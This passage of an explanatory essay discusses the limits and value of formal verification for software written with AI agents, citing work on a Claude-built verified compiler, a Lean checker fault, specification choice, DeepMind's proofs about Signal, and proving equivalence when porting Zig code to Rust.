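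A compiler with valid proofs can still need repairs. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) later tested Axon on random inputs, most of which exposed a defect or made the compiler discard one of its own optimisations. Discarding an optimisation is safe because the compiler continues without it, and the defects were in parts that the proofs did not cover. After a small number of repairs, neither problem occurred on new random inputs. He concluded that Claude had left isolated mistakes and had not tailored the compiler to the few programs he used while developing it.

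The proof checker can have bugs too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean, a system similar to Rocq, that made it mark an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, so it does not undermine proofs that the kernel has checked. It is still a good reason to rerun an important proof with a separate checker instead of relying on the result shown on screen.

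For these reasons, Keles (2026) wants people to name the property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified" (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Gunton did this for an October 2025 announcement by Succinct Labs that it and another company had worked together to verify the core parts of a system for proving that programs ran correctly. He found that they had proved strong properties for some parts, but he also described known limits and other, recently discovered gaps.

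Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about Anthropic's software. The head of Claude Code had Claude write formal models of one of the company's programs, which led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification specialises in such work, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct. Proofs have become easy enough to produce that the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

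A proof can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read those definitions in 130 hours. Reading Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust at the same speed would take 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

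Deciding what to prove is much easier for a port, because the old program can serve as the specification. The proof would show that, for every input, the Rust function returns what the Zig function returned. Dasu and colleagues proved statements of this kind for most of their small programs, though three were too complex for their tool to finish. Nobody seems to have tried this on Bun. The whole program is far too large and depends too much on its surroundings, but some of its parsers only take in text and return a result. A proof for one of those would cover every input, including files with an odd number of bytes.
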